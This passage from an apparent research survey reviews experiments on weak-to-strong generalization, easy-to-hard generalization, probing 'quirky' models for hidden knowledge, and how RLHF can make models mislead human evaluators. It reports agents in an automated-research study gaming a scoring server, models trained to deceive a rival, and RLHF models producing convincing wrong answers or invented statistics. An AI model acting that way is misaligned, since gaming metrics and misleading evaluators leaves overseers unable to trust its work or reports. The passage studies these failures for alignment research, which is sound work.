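If copying depends on how hard the errors are to predict, changing the type of error should change PGR even when the number of errors stays the same. Burns and colleagues tested this by taking activations from a mid-sized model as it read science questions. A simulated supervisor used only some of the numbers in these activations, while the student used all of them. The student could therefore reproduce the supervisor's method exactly, and it did little better than the supervisor.

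When they replaced these labels with correct ones and flipped enough at random to keep the same accuracy, the student was much more accurate than its labels. When they randomly flipped some labels from a supervisor that used 300 numbers, the student recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy, filtering out the random errors but keeping the systematic ones. This agrees with the description-length calculation and Krestnikov's experiments.

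They then fine-tuned full language models on labels with several kinds of error, all equally frequent, and PGR varied greatly between them. When the wrong labels were all on the longest prompts, students learned the errors much faster than they learned a real weak model's errors. Students often kept improving throughout training if the errors were random.

In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues made the supervisor trivial to copy by adding a sentence to each prompt that gave its verdict, such as "I think this is correct", and asking what the model thought. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, although students still beat their supervisors by a meaningful margin on several tasks.

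This is probably the strongest evidence in the study against the default claim. The students presumably knew as much as before, but their answers showed almost none of it once copying was easy. But the test is harsher than most real training because it gave the student the supervisor's answer. A human simulator has to work out what a person would say, which is much easier for some questions than others. In the SmartVault, for example, a flawless image of the diamond makes it very easy.

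### A follow-up with open models

The research group EleutherAI repeated the basic experiment with openly available models, using the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 as the supervisor and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as the student. It left out four datasets on which every model was almost perfect, and the student beat its supervisor on all 21 others. The effect therefore doesn't depend on anything specific to OpenAI's models.

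Attempts to strengthen the effect mostly failed. The confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement wasn't statistically significant. The loss had also made little difference for models of about this size in the original experiments. Letting the student relabel its training data and then training a fresh copy on the new labels gave no consistent gain. Replacing the labels with a probe's predictions, or using a probe to discard suspicious labels, usually made the results worse.

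EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already draw out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. If so, a PGR below 1 is mostly due to gaps in the student's knowledge, which would support the default claim. But the failure of a few remedies is weak evidence for this, especially since the confidence loss had worked much better on larger models. EleutherAI also stresses that someone has to verify that a model has generalized well, which requires a more reliable source of truth than ordinary human labels.

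### Why a student might not copy the mistakes

EleutherAI's Bayesian explanation of the effect closely matches the description-length argument. The labels favor the supervisor's rule, but pretraining gives the truth a higher prior probability, which can outweigh a limited number of labels. This predicts both the early success and the later copying.

The essay *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), which shares its title with the OpenAI paper, compares the student to someone reading a textbook full of typos. A reader who considers only grammatical sentences can't learn to predict the typos, so they learn roughly what a corrected edition would teach. The essay cites a theoretical result that weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the student can't fit the supervisor's mistakes without making additional errors.

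For example, suppose a supervisor calls whales fish but correctly calls dolphins and porpoises mammals. A student that represents all three animals similarly can't easily copy the mistake about whales without also getting the other two wrong. If the supervisor calls all three fish, the student can easily copy the mistake. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) presents a similar idea mathematically, showing that a supervisor's errors harm the student where they overlap with patterns the student's representation can easily express.

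Other theories explain weak-to-strong generalization differently. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) sorts earlier work by whether it assumes that the student can represent more than the supervisor, that training constrains the student more heavily than the supervisor, or that training stops early. It then studies a linear model in which the student has none of these advantages, and identifies the number of examples the supervisor labels as another important factor. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) attributes the effect to early stopping. The student first learns the simple patterns in the labels, which include the target, and training ends before the more complicated patterns have changed it much.

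*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) examines whether a student's error can fall faster than its supervisor's as the amount of data grows. In the simple networks it analyzes, this is impossible if the supervisor's settings are already optimal. If they aren't, and most of the supervisor's error comes from variance, meaning error that depends on the particular training data it received, a suitable student's error can always fall faster. If most of the supervisor's error comes from systematic bias, this is possible only in some cases.

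Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, are more pessimistic about ordinary fine-tuning. In their model, the student starts with one bias and the supervisor's labels have another. Training can follow the labels closely and take on the supervisor's bias, or stay close to the original student and keep the student's. No compromise between them removes both. If ε_w² and ε_s² are the squared biases of the supervisor and the original student, the expected error is at least

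[1/(1 + η)]² ε_w² + [η/(1 + η)]² ε_s²,

plus a further term that is never negative, where η sets how strongly training holds the student near its starting point.

Their alternative is to use the weak labels only to show the strong model what kind of answer to give. For instance, to make GPT-3.5 talk like a pirate, they used a weaker model's pirate-style answers as examples. One of these answers wrongly named John Wayne as the actor who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. When they put other examples in the prompt and asked GPT-3.5 the same question, it answered like a pirate but correctly named Paul Newman. They could then fine-tune it on these improved answers. A version fine-tuned directly on the weak answers replied to a request for rhymes with pirate talk and no rhymes, although the original model had no trouble with the request.

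These theories disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about the supervisor's errors. Ordinary training tends to correct errors that are random or don't fit the student's way of representing the world, but it mostly doesn't correct errors that form a consistent pattern the student can easily learn. The theories therefore support the default claim only to the extent that human errors are the kind that training corrects.

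### What pretraining contributes

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested when the effect appears during pretraining, using 154 copies of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B saved at different points. They froze each copy and trained a linear readout on top of it with labels from a 1-billion-parameter supervisor. The task was to judge which replies were more helpful or less harmful.

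The earliest copies did no better than the supervisor. Later ones did better, but the gains eventually levelled off. A copy's final result tracked how accurately a linear probe could read the right answer from its activations more closely than it tracked how well the copy predicted text. For Pythia on the harmlessness task, probe accuracy explained about 90% of the variation in results. Training on weak labels seems to work best when the right answer is already easy to read from the model's activations, which links weak-to-strong generalization to the truth directions that other researchers have found.

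Their theory also explains the plateau. A pretrained student starts close enough to the truth for training to pull it closer, but the supervisor's bias limits how close it can get. One term in their bound on the student's remaining error grows with the square of that bias. In simulations, students that trained for too long drifted back toward the supervisor's level.

Awano and Suzuki's *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes the process as feature elicitation. In their model, pretraining has taught the student which small region of its representation is relevant to a task, and the weak labels then teach it the right direction within that region. Awano and Suzuki prove that the number of training steps this takes grows roughly as s^(3/2), where s is the number of dimensions in the region, and does not depend on the size of the whole representation.

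In a simulation with 1,024 dimensions and a relevant region of 128 dimensions, suitable parts of the student reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the right direction, where 1 is perfect. The student also kept its knowledge of another task. A student given standard fine-tuning on correct labels lost that knowledge and hadn't finished learning the new task after 20 million steps, while the weak-to-strong method took 10,000.

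*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) uses a simple experiment to show why labels are necessary. In the experiment's dataset, the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The unsupervised method did no better than chance because the model had not been told that mentioning the sun was the criterion. Even a poor supervisor's labels could have supplied that information.

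Awano and Suzuki's theorem gives less support to honest reporting than the word "elicitation" suggests. It assumes that the supervisor already points almost exactly in the right direction, and it doesn't guarantee that the student will get closer to that direction than the supervisor's error allows. The student surpasses the supervisor by learning the task while keeping its other abilities. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, the method also has the student generate its own inputs and transforms the supervisor's scores before training on them. The theorem therefore explains how rough labels could point a model to something it already knows, but it doesn't cover a supervisor who is consistently wrong.

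### AI agents search for better methods

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues in which AI agents looked for better ways to train a model on a weaker model's labels. The study used the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 as the supervisor and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 as the student. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred.

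Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, including ordinary training on the weak labels. Their best PGR was 0.23. They then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 after five days and 800 combined hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000.

One of the winning methods, with a PGR of 0.93, builds on Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which looks for a truth direction without using labels:

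1. Train a CCS probe on each layer of the student and keep the one with the lowest loss. Use the weak labels to decide which end of its scale means "better".
2. Give each training example a weight. If the probe and the weak label agree, use the confidence of whichever is more confident. If they disagree, make the weight very small.
3. Sample examples according to these weights and fine-tune the student on them for one pass, showing each pair of replies in both orders.
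4. Try small random changes to the student's parameters on 200 unlabeled examples. Move toward the changes that make its answers more confident and less dependent on which reply comes first.
5. Repeat all of this with 16 random seeds and average the predictions, after removing outliers.

The supervisor has much less influence here than in ordinary fine-tuning. Its labels orient the probe and guide one pass of training, but the last stage relies entirely on the student's consistency. The high PGR suggests that the student already had most of the information it needed, and that ordinary training on weak labels left much of it unused.

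So the 0.23 is more relevant to the default claim than the 0.97. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked to a scoring server, which used the correct answers to calculate PGR. Nobody could calculate it this way for questions that people can't answer. Some agents exploited the server, for example by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score rose. Others tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score highest. On a coding task, an agent ran the programs to see whether they worked, bypassing both the supervisor and the student. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers detected and disqualified entries that cheated.

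Tests on other tasks are a better guide to whether the methods work. The agents' best method had a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding, still about double the best result from the human-tuned methods. Another leading method reached 0.75 on math but made the student worse on coding, where the student's initial judgments, which the method relied on, were much less accurate.

Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. This method estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, partly from the strong model's own preferences, and trains on the corrected labels. On the small models it had a PGR of 0.78. On Sonnet 4, it improved the score by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The model's initial preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they failed to draw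 those preferences out because they had the model choose between A and B without reasoning first. A single attempt can't show that the approach fails on large models, but there is no evidence yet that the gains carry over.

### Are people easier to imitate than small models?

The most serious objection to all these experiments is that a large language model has had little practice predicting a small model's mistakes but a lot of practice predicting people's. Burns and colleagues call this problem "imitation saliency" and admit that it may make their results look too good. It could also explain why larger students copied their supervisors less, since a larger model may be worse at imitating a tiny classifier and still be better at imitating a person.

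The experiments on artificial errors make this objection hard to dismiss, because PGR fell almost to zero when copying was trivial. A student's knowledge doesn't keep it from copying errors that are easy enough to imitate. Burns and colleagues also note that the answers to many of their questions may have appeared, at least indirectly, in the student's pretraining text. That exposure doesn't explain the whole effect, since students still recovered between 40% and 60% of the gap in a separate test using image models that had never trained on image labels. However, that experiment didn't test whether students imitate people.

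One reply is that exact imitation is hard. The 2025 essay *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* points out that emulating an old game console takes a computer much more powerful than the console. A student may likewise need to be far stronger than its supervisor to reproduce all of the supervisor's errors. Human labelers' careless slips and disagreements are also hard to imitate because they are mostly unpredictable.

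This reply works better for today's models than for much stronger ones. According to the essay itself, a strong enough student with enough data would probably end up mimicking its supervisor, and the essay proposes limiting the total influence of the weak labels, however many there are. A student can also give dishonest answers without imitating people exactly, just by predicting the mistakes that most people share, such as believing a convincing image. These mistakes are the easiest to predict.

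There is little direct evidence about human supervisors. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, five people labeled examples for a task on which pretrained models are far better than humans. Their labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate on the test questions. Errors that don't contradict one another give a student model less evidence that they are errors, though they aren't necessarily easy to predict. Burns and colleagues suggested checking more directly by having third graders supervise the strongest available models and seeing whether the results resemble those with small-model supervisors. If the models corrected children's mistakes about as well as they correct a small model's, the objection would be much weaker.

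## Training on easy questions and testing on hard ones

In weak-to-strong experiments, the student gets a label for every training question, many of them wrong. The naive training strategy is meant to avoid wrong labels by training only on questions people can answer reliably. It therefore depends on easy-to-hard generalization, which means good performance on hard questions after training only on easy ones.

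### Filling in the empty cell

Christiano proposed a way to test this in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021). Suppose a model such as GPT-3 has learned to predict English and French text but has seen few translations. It must understand a good deal of French to predict French text. Developers then train the model to answer questions in English about French sentences, such as what a word means or how the speaker feels.

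The developers can look up words in a dictionary and rules in a grammar book, but they can't judge tone. They train on the first two subjects and hope for honest answers about the third:

| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the knowledge to predict text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gives accurate answers | Yes | Yes | ? |

Bilingual speakers can grade the answers about tone, so the experimenters can fill in the empty cell. The experimenters can also train a second model on all three subjects to see how well the first could have done.

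The experiment is deliberately limited to subjects where the model's abilities already generalize. For example, the model already uses tone to predict text, so ignorance alone can't explain a bad answer about tone. For this reason, Christiano was skeptical of people who would accept a failure in current models but expect smarter ones to succeed.

Christiano wanted only three to five categories, although machine learning usually works better with many. In the situation that matters, difficulty may rise in only a few big jumps, from questions people can answer quickly, to those that need careful thought, to those where only a very thorough analysis catches the mistakes, to those people never get right.

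He guessed that training on two categories would not be enough for the third. He thought success was much more likely if developers also trained the model to give plausible answers about tone. A person who knows no French can tell that "en colère means 'angry'" doesn't answer the question "Is the author angry or sad?" Developers could reject such answers, and answers that conflict with the sentence's literal meaning. This adds a "gives plausible answers" row to the grid, which training fills in for all three subjects.

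A false account of tone has to pass every check, so each new check rules out some ways of being wrong. If the model must also be accurate about grammar and definitions, telling the truth about everything might be the easiest policy left to learn. However, the checks might only make wrong answers more convincing. Christiano put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%.

He didn't expect a model like GPT-3 to fail by telling people what they want to hear. If it generalized well, that more advanced failure would be the main remaining reason for pessimism. If it generalized badly, researchers would have a more mundane problem to study, and the result would count against relying on generalization but not against using AI to help people check answers.

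His biggest concern about the test was that pretraining text contains many honest explanations of French but little convincing nonsense about it. This could make honesty about French easier to learn than honesty about subjects nobody understands. He suggested repeating the test with a model that plays Go or StarCraft and has to explain what is happening in the game.

### Easy science questions, hard science questions

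Several later experiments varied the questions' difficulty instead of their subject. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, used school science questions, high-school and college questions in science and mathematics, trivia that requires combining facts, and arithmetic word problems. They sorted the questions by seven measures of difficulty, including school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps.

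They then tested Llama 2 70B on hard questions only, after showing it either easy or hard examples. In the main experiments, the "training" was just eight or ten solved questions in the prompt. Their measure was the supervision gap recovered (SGR):

SGR = (easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised),

where the terms are accuracy on hard questions after easy examples, hard examples or no examples. If the model gets 50% right with no examples, 57% with easy ones and 60% with hard ones, then SGR is 0.7. This resembles performance gap recovered (PGR), but the baseline is the same model without examples, not a weaker supervisor.

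SGR was between 70% and 100% on all four datasets. On the college questions, it stayed near 100% for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. SGR was lower when the examples were much easier than the test. The model recovered 74% of the gap on college questions with eighth-grade science examples and 57% with third-grade examples.

Training on easy examples also worked better than training on hard ones when the hard ones had more wrong labels. In one test, the easy data gave better results on college questions once 10% of its labels and 20% of the hard data's labels were wrong. This supports the idea behind the naive strategy, that a developer may do better with clean labels on easy questions than with unreliable labels on hard ones.

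Hase and colleagues suggest that the examples encourage the model to answer from an internal representation of truth, which should work the same way for easy and hard questions. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. They also couldn't rule out that the model had seen some of the test answers during pretraining.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a much less favorable conclusion. They defined difficulty by which questions language models get wrong. In their formula, a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

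1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

Researchers fitted a formula to the results of thousands of models. Under this formula, a model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question that matches its ability and about a 12% chance on one that is two units harder. They divided each of six datasets into ten groups by difficulty, then fine-tuned seven models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on one group at a time.

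The models improved most on questions similar in difficulty to those they were trained on. The gains shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and sometimes a model did worse than it had before fine-tuning. Larger models showed the same pattern.

Part of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "hard". Difficulty for models had little to do with difficulty for people. In one set of competition mathematics problems, the number of reasoning steps had a correlation of −0.08 with difficulty for models. Human difficulty is the more relevant measure because the default claim concerns questions that people can't check. Also, if nearly every model gets a question wrong, the model being tested may have no knowledge to report.

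The baselines also differ. Kordi and colleagues started with models that developers had already trained to follow instructions, so a few more easy examples may have elicited little more of what the models knew. But ignorance can't explain the cases where fine-tuning lowered accuracy, because those models could answer the hard questions better before they were trained on correct answers to easy ones, and weak labels had a similar effect in chess.

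### Judging solutions instead of writing them

A reporter in the SmartVault only has to judge plans, which may generalize better than inventing them. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* with competition problems rated from level 1 to level 5. They trained evaluators on levels 1 to 3 to check whether each step of a solution was correct, then used the evaluators' scores on problems from all five levels.

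In one use of the evaluator, a model wrote many solutions to a problem, and each solution's vote for its final answer counted in proportion to the evaluator's score. This beat an ordinary majority vote, by a larger margin on the hard problems. Taking the highest-scoring solution worked less well. Sun and colleagues suspect that this selected solutions the evaluator had overrated, which is the same danger a planner creates for a reporter.

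The other use was reinforcement learning, with the evaluator supplying rewards. Accuracy, in percent, changed as follows for a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Training data | Stage | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K, with human labels for each step | Before | 28.2 | 12.2 | 19.8 |
| | After | 45.4 | 14.9 | 29.4 |
| MetaMath, with automatic labels for each step | Before | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
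| | After | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |

The final accuracy of 34.0% was slightly better than the 33.0% of an earlier model trained on problems from every level. But most of the improvement was on easy problems, and accuracy on hard ones rose by only 2.7 points in one case and 1.1 in the other. With a different reinforcement-learning method, adding hard problems that only the evaluator could score lowered accuracy on levels 4 and 5 from 16.0% to 10.7%.

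The approach also helped somewhat in programming. When an evaluator trained only on introductory problems picked the best of 16 programs, the share of interview-level problems that a 34-billion-parameter model fully solved rose from 6.0% to 10.7%. So the evaluators carried over some ability to judge harder work.

### What a harder question can't separate

Experts know the answers to all these hard questions. A model could fit third-grade science labels by imitating a child, a teacher or a physicist. A high score on college physics rules out imitating the child, but a model that imitates the physicist would score about as well as one that reports its own beliefs.

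Suppose a direct translator answers 90% of college questions correctly and a simulator of experts answers 85%. Each correct answer multiplies the odds that a model is the translator by 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06. Now suppose we ask questions that even experts usually get wrong, and the translator is still right 90% of the time but the simulator only 10%. One correct answer then multiplies the odds by 9. If the questions are independent, it would take nearly 40 correct answers in a row on college questions to provide as much evidence.

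Success on harder questions makes some failures less likely. It shows that training on easy answers needn't limit a model to what the people who wrote them know, and that the model's rule isn't just a shortcut that works on easy questions. But it is only weak evidence about which of the two reporters training has produced.

Harder questions can also differ less from the training questions than they seem to. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained Qwen models on easy planning problems. Most training methods improved results on harder problems of the same form, although plain supervised fine-tuning did not. When the problems called for the same procedures in a different representation, the gains were close to zero or negative. This result concerns ability rather than honesty, but it suggests that success on problems with more steps is poor evidence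 that a model will succeed on an unfamiliar kind of question.

### Tests designed to expose the wrong rule

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) looked for questions on which a good rule and its likely substitutes would lead to different answers. They trained reward models to choose which of two responses better followed an instruction, then tested the models on a different type of instruction, using 69 combinations of training and test data. The largest model was the 30-billion-parameter version of LLaMA.

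The main measure, elicitation, is a model's accuracy on the test questions divided by the accuracy it can reach after training on that type of question. For example, a model trained to judge Python programs was 84% accurate on questions about US history. Its elicitation was 87%, which implies that it could have reached about 97% after training on history questions.

Some of the tests were very different from the training data, shifting from easy problems to hard ones, from English to Spanish, or from ordinary Python to a version with altered rules. Average elicitation across these "extreme" shifts was 85%, which seems to strongly support the default claim.

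Other tests probed for particular mistakes, and here average elicitation was only 53%. Since there were two responses to choose from, that is close to guessing. The reward models often made these errors:

- When an instruction said not to write in capitals but mentioned a $100 reward for doing so, they preferred the response that took the money.
- When an instruction asked for a wrong answer, they preferred the right one.
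- When a question invited a common misconception, they preferred the misconception.

The same models that did well on the extreme shifts made these mistakes. They had learned to judge responses by something that usually accompanies following instructions, so their 85% wasn't evidence that they had learned to judge instruction-following itself.

Clymer and colleagues think the models favored responses that sound like people on the internet. They compared the 30-billion-parameter reward model with a simple rule that picks whichever response is more probable under the original language model. The reward model agreed with this rule on 70% of test items but was right on only 66%.

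One explanation is that unsurprising responses were usually correct in the training data, so the reward model learned to look for them. If so, the reward model should have shared more mistakes with the simple rule of picking the less surprising response when that rule had worked better in training, but the correlation was only 0.2. Another explanation, also with weak evidence, is that the kinds of speaker common in pretraining text are more salient to the model than instruction-following is. If that's true, salience can favor a human-like persona instead of the direct translator it is supposed to favor.

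Larger models did better on the extreme shifts but not on the probing ones. Their mistakes also overlapped more with those of the simple rule. This is some evidence against the view that models generalize more honestly as they become smarter, but the models differed in size by only about a factor of ten.

Reading the models' activations helped a little. On the 15 shifts chosen for the final benchmark, a method had to beat the simple rule, and the largest possible improvement was 48 points. Ordinary fine-tuning gained 4 points. The best method, which used the difference between the average activations for good and bad responses, gained 12 points, but that method was still near or below chance on six of the 15 shifts.

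Clymer and colleagues went looking for failures, so the 53% doesn't estimate how often models mislead people in ordinary use. Some of the failures also aren't dishonest. A reward model that chooses a true answer when the instruction asks for a false one fails to follow the instruction, but it hasn't got the facts wrong. The test with misconceptions is the most relevant to honest reporting, because it covers questions where popular belief is false. But Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pass every test in the benchmark by imitating careful human judgment.

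### Quirky models

Unlike these studies, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) starts with models that know the answer and say something else. The team built 96 such models by fine-tuning eight pretrained models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets of questions with two possible answers.

Each prompt named either Alice or Bob. When it named Alice, the training labels were correct. When it named Bob, they followed a rule that produced consistent and somewhat plausible mistakes:

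| Question | What Bob's answer depends on |
|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | Whether its first digit is one too high |
| Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | Whether it is east of the prime meridian |
| Did this author write this book? | Whether the author's first name is right |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Whether the second contains a word such as "not" |

Asked about 21 + 45, the model should accept 66 for Alice and 76 for Bob.

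Linear probes served as the reporter. In the most demanding test, the researchers trained a probe on prompts with Alice's name and the easiest quarter of the questions, then tested it on prompts with Bob's name and the hardest quarter. In training, the correct answer was also the answer the model was about to give, so a probe could succeed either by reading the model's knowledge or by predicting its answer. Only a probe that had learned to predict the model's answer would repeat Bob's mistakes in the test.

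The best method was a logistic-regression probe that compared the activations for the two possible answers. It recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance when only the name changed, and 75% when the questions also became harder.

These percentages are PGR calculated from AUROC instead of accuracy. The floor was 0.53, from probes trained on Bob's answers, and the ceiling was 0.87, from probes trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best probe reached about 0.79 on Bob's hard questions, so the 75% is the share of the gap between floor and ceiling that it closed, not the share of questions it got right.

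On the hard questions with Bob's name, the best probe recovered 92% of the gap for the hemispheres dataset but only 40% for a set of school science questions. More capable base models gave better results on average, which is encouraging for the default claim.

The models still represented the correct answers after learning to answer as Bob. When trained on correct labels from Bob's prompts, a probe could read the right answer almost as well there (0.862) as in Alice's prompts (0.867). For probes trained on Alice's prompts, the choice of layer made a big difference. In the middle layers, they usually kept tracking the truth on Bob's prompts, but in later layers some followed whatever the model was going to say. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer that was nearly as informative as the best one, which they could choose without looking at Bob's data.

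Probes could also find things other than the truth. Probes trained on Bob's labels and tested on Alice's prompts again failed to follow the model's output, and tended to keep giving Bob's answers. The model seems to represent both sets of answers whichever name is in the prompt, and the labels determine which set the probe finds.

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), the method that finds its direction without labels, recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on questions of every kind, including Bob's. Its advantage was that it rarely switched to predicting the model's output.

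Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect that something was wrong without finding the right answer. They recorded the outputs of probes at every layer for Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual the pattern was on a new question. If μ is the average pattern and Σ describes how its parts vary together, the distance of a new pattern x is

√[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)].

The best detectors separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95, although they had seen no examples from Bob. An owner of the SmartVault could use such a detector to reject a plan without knowing what the plan does. The owner would still have to choose a threshold, and the detector might also flag an honest answer to an unusually hard question.

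### How close Bob is to the original worry

This is good evidence that a simple reporter can state what a model knows when the model's own answer is false. It is weaker evidence about the human simulator, a reporter that says what people believe, because the probe's training labels ruled out answering as Bob would. The probe learned from questions such as whether 21 + 45 is 76, where the correct label is "no" and Bob would say "yes". In ARC's problem, people are right about every training question, so no label rules out the human simulator.

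The word "Bob" also gives the model a clear signal to switch from one way of answering to another. Mallen and colleagues point out that a model might instead always use a single untruthful method that gives wrong answers only on questions people can't check. A human simulator is such a method, and their experiment didn't cover this case.

Teaching a model both the right answers and a rule for getting them wrong is also artificial. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) proposes instead using censored Chinese models, which were not built for the experiment. These models are a more realistic case of hidden knowledge, though people still know the censored facts.

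### When truth and the expected answer coincide

The later layers in the quirky models show how a probe can score perfectly in training and then track the wrong thing. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) isolates this problem in a simple game. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true bit and tell a rival the opposite.

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to the rival every time. A probe fitted only to conversations with the ally was then almost always wrong about the truth in conversations with the rival (AUROC 0.006), although another probe could recover the truth perfectly from the same activations.

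With the ally, the true bit is always the same as the answer the model is supposed to give, so fitting a probe to one is the same calculation as fitting it to the other. Jayabahu calls this complete overlap in the training labels "perfect aliasing". With the rival, the two are always opposites, so their AUROCs must add up to 1, and the 0.006 for truth means 0.994 for the answer the model is supposed to give.

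More testing on honest conversations doesn't help. In a version of the game with Llama 3.1 8B, which was simply told to deceive rivals, two probes were 100% accurate with the ally, and nothing in the ally's conversations showed which one to trust. On the same conversations with the rival, one probe, which came from a slightly different prompt, had an AUROC of 0.986, and the other had 0.080.

As with the quirky models, the choice of layer mattered. Among the models Jayabahu plotted, those whose final-layer probes gave reversed answers all had an earlier layer where probes fitted to the ally's conversations were perfect. In two other models, which had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, even the final-layer probes mostly tracked the truth, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. So a probe trained on these ambiguous labels can learn the wrong reading, but it doesn't always.

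When Jayabahu fitted the probe to conversations with both the ally and the rival, using the true bit as the label, its AUROC rose to 1.000. This fit used about twice as many examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating truth from the prescribed answer. The game is also very easy in that the prompt states the bit, so the probe may be detecting a stored copy rather than anything like a belief. When the model had to infer the bit, none of the versions Jayabahu tested reliably deceived the rival.

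Developers could apply the same remedy to a reporter by staging thefts hidden by a fake image and labeling the diamond as gone. As in ARC's example of the operator and the observer, those labels would rule out a reporter that always answers according to the image, but not one that answers as the people who staged the thefts would.

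## What feedback training does to honest reporting

Most of the experiments so far trained models on fixed labels, which can pass on mistakes that people made before training began. Developers also train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people or automated graders approve of. This can teach a model errors that no labeler made, because the model keeps writing new answers and training reinforces the ones that graders wrongly accept.

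### How approval can favor convincing answers

RLHF usually works like this:

1. The model writes answers to many prompts, and people rate them or choose the ones they prefer.
2. A reward model learns to predict these judgments.
3. The model writes new answers, and the reward model scores them.
4. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, and steps 3 and 4 repeat many times.

An answer's truth affects its score only through what people noticed in step 1. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and what score the reward model gives it. Developers want correct answers, but training teaches the model to get a higher score. People tend to overlook subtle errors and to approve of flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. A reward model that imitates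 people learns the same tendencies.

Suppose a share p of a model's answers are correct, and people approve of a share a of the correct answers and a share b of the wrong ones. Overall approval is then

A = pa + (1 − p)b.

Training can raise approval by making more answers correct or by making wrong answers more convincing. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and people approve 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Overall approval is then 60%. Getting another 10 answers in every 100 right adds 4 percentage points, while persuading people to approve another 10% of the wrong answers adds 5. If people already approve 70% of the wrong answers, another 10 correct answers add only 1 point, but the same gain in persuasion still adds 5. The incentive to be correct therefore weakens as the model becomes more persuasive. On easy questions, people catch nearly every mistake,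 so getting more answers right raises approval much more.

Feedback training can also make a rare persuasive habit common. Suppose one answer in 100 cites invented statistics, and people approve of 95% of those answers but only 70% of the others. If each round of training multiplies the odds of the habit by 0.95/0.70, about 18% of answers will cite invented statistics after 10 rounds and about 82% after 20.

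All of this can happen even if the model doesn't know that its answer is wrong. The behavior also differs slightly from a human simulator's, because a model that invents a statistic changes the evidence that people see. Christiano's broader term, the instrumental policy, covers both behaviors.

### More convincing but no more correct

Wen and colleagues tested this with models of 7 billion parameters. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained this model with two reward models, one based on human judgments of such arguments and one based on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. In the other task, a model wrote Python programs. The evaluators in a pilot study had checked each program with only two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program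 that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

People then judged answers from before and after the training. They had three minutes for each argument and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct judgments.

| Source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
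| Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Two simple program tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and tested them a little more, so they hadn't stopped trying. When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from flaws in the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

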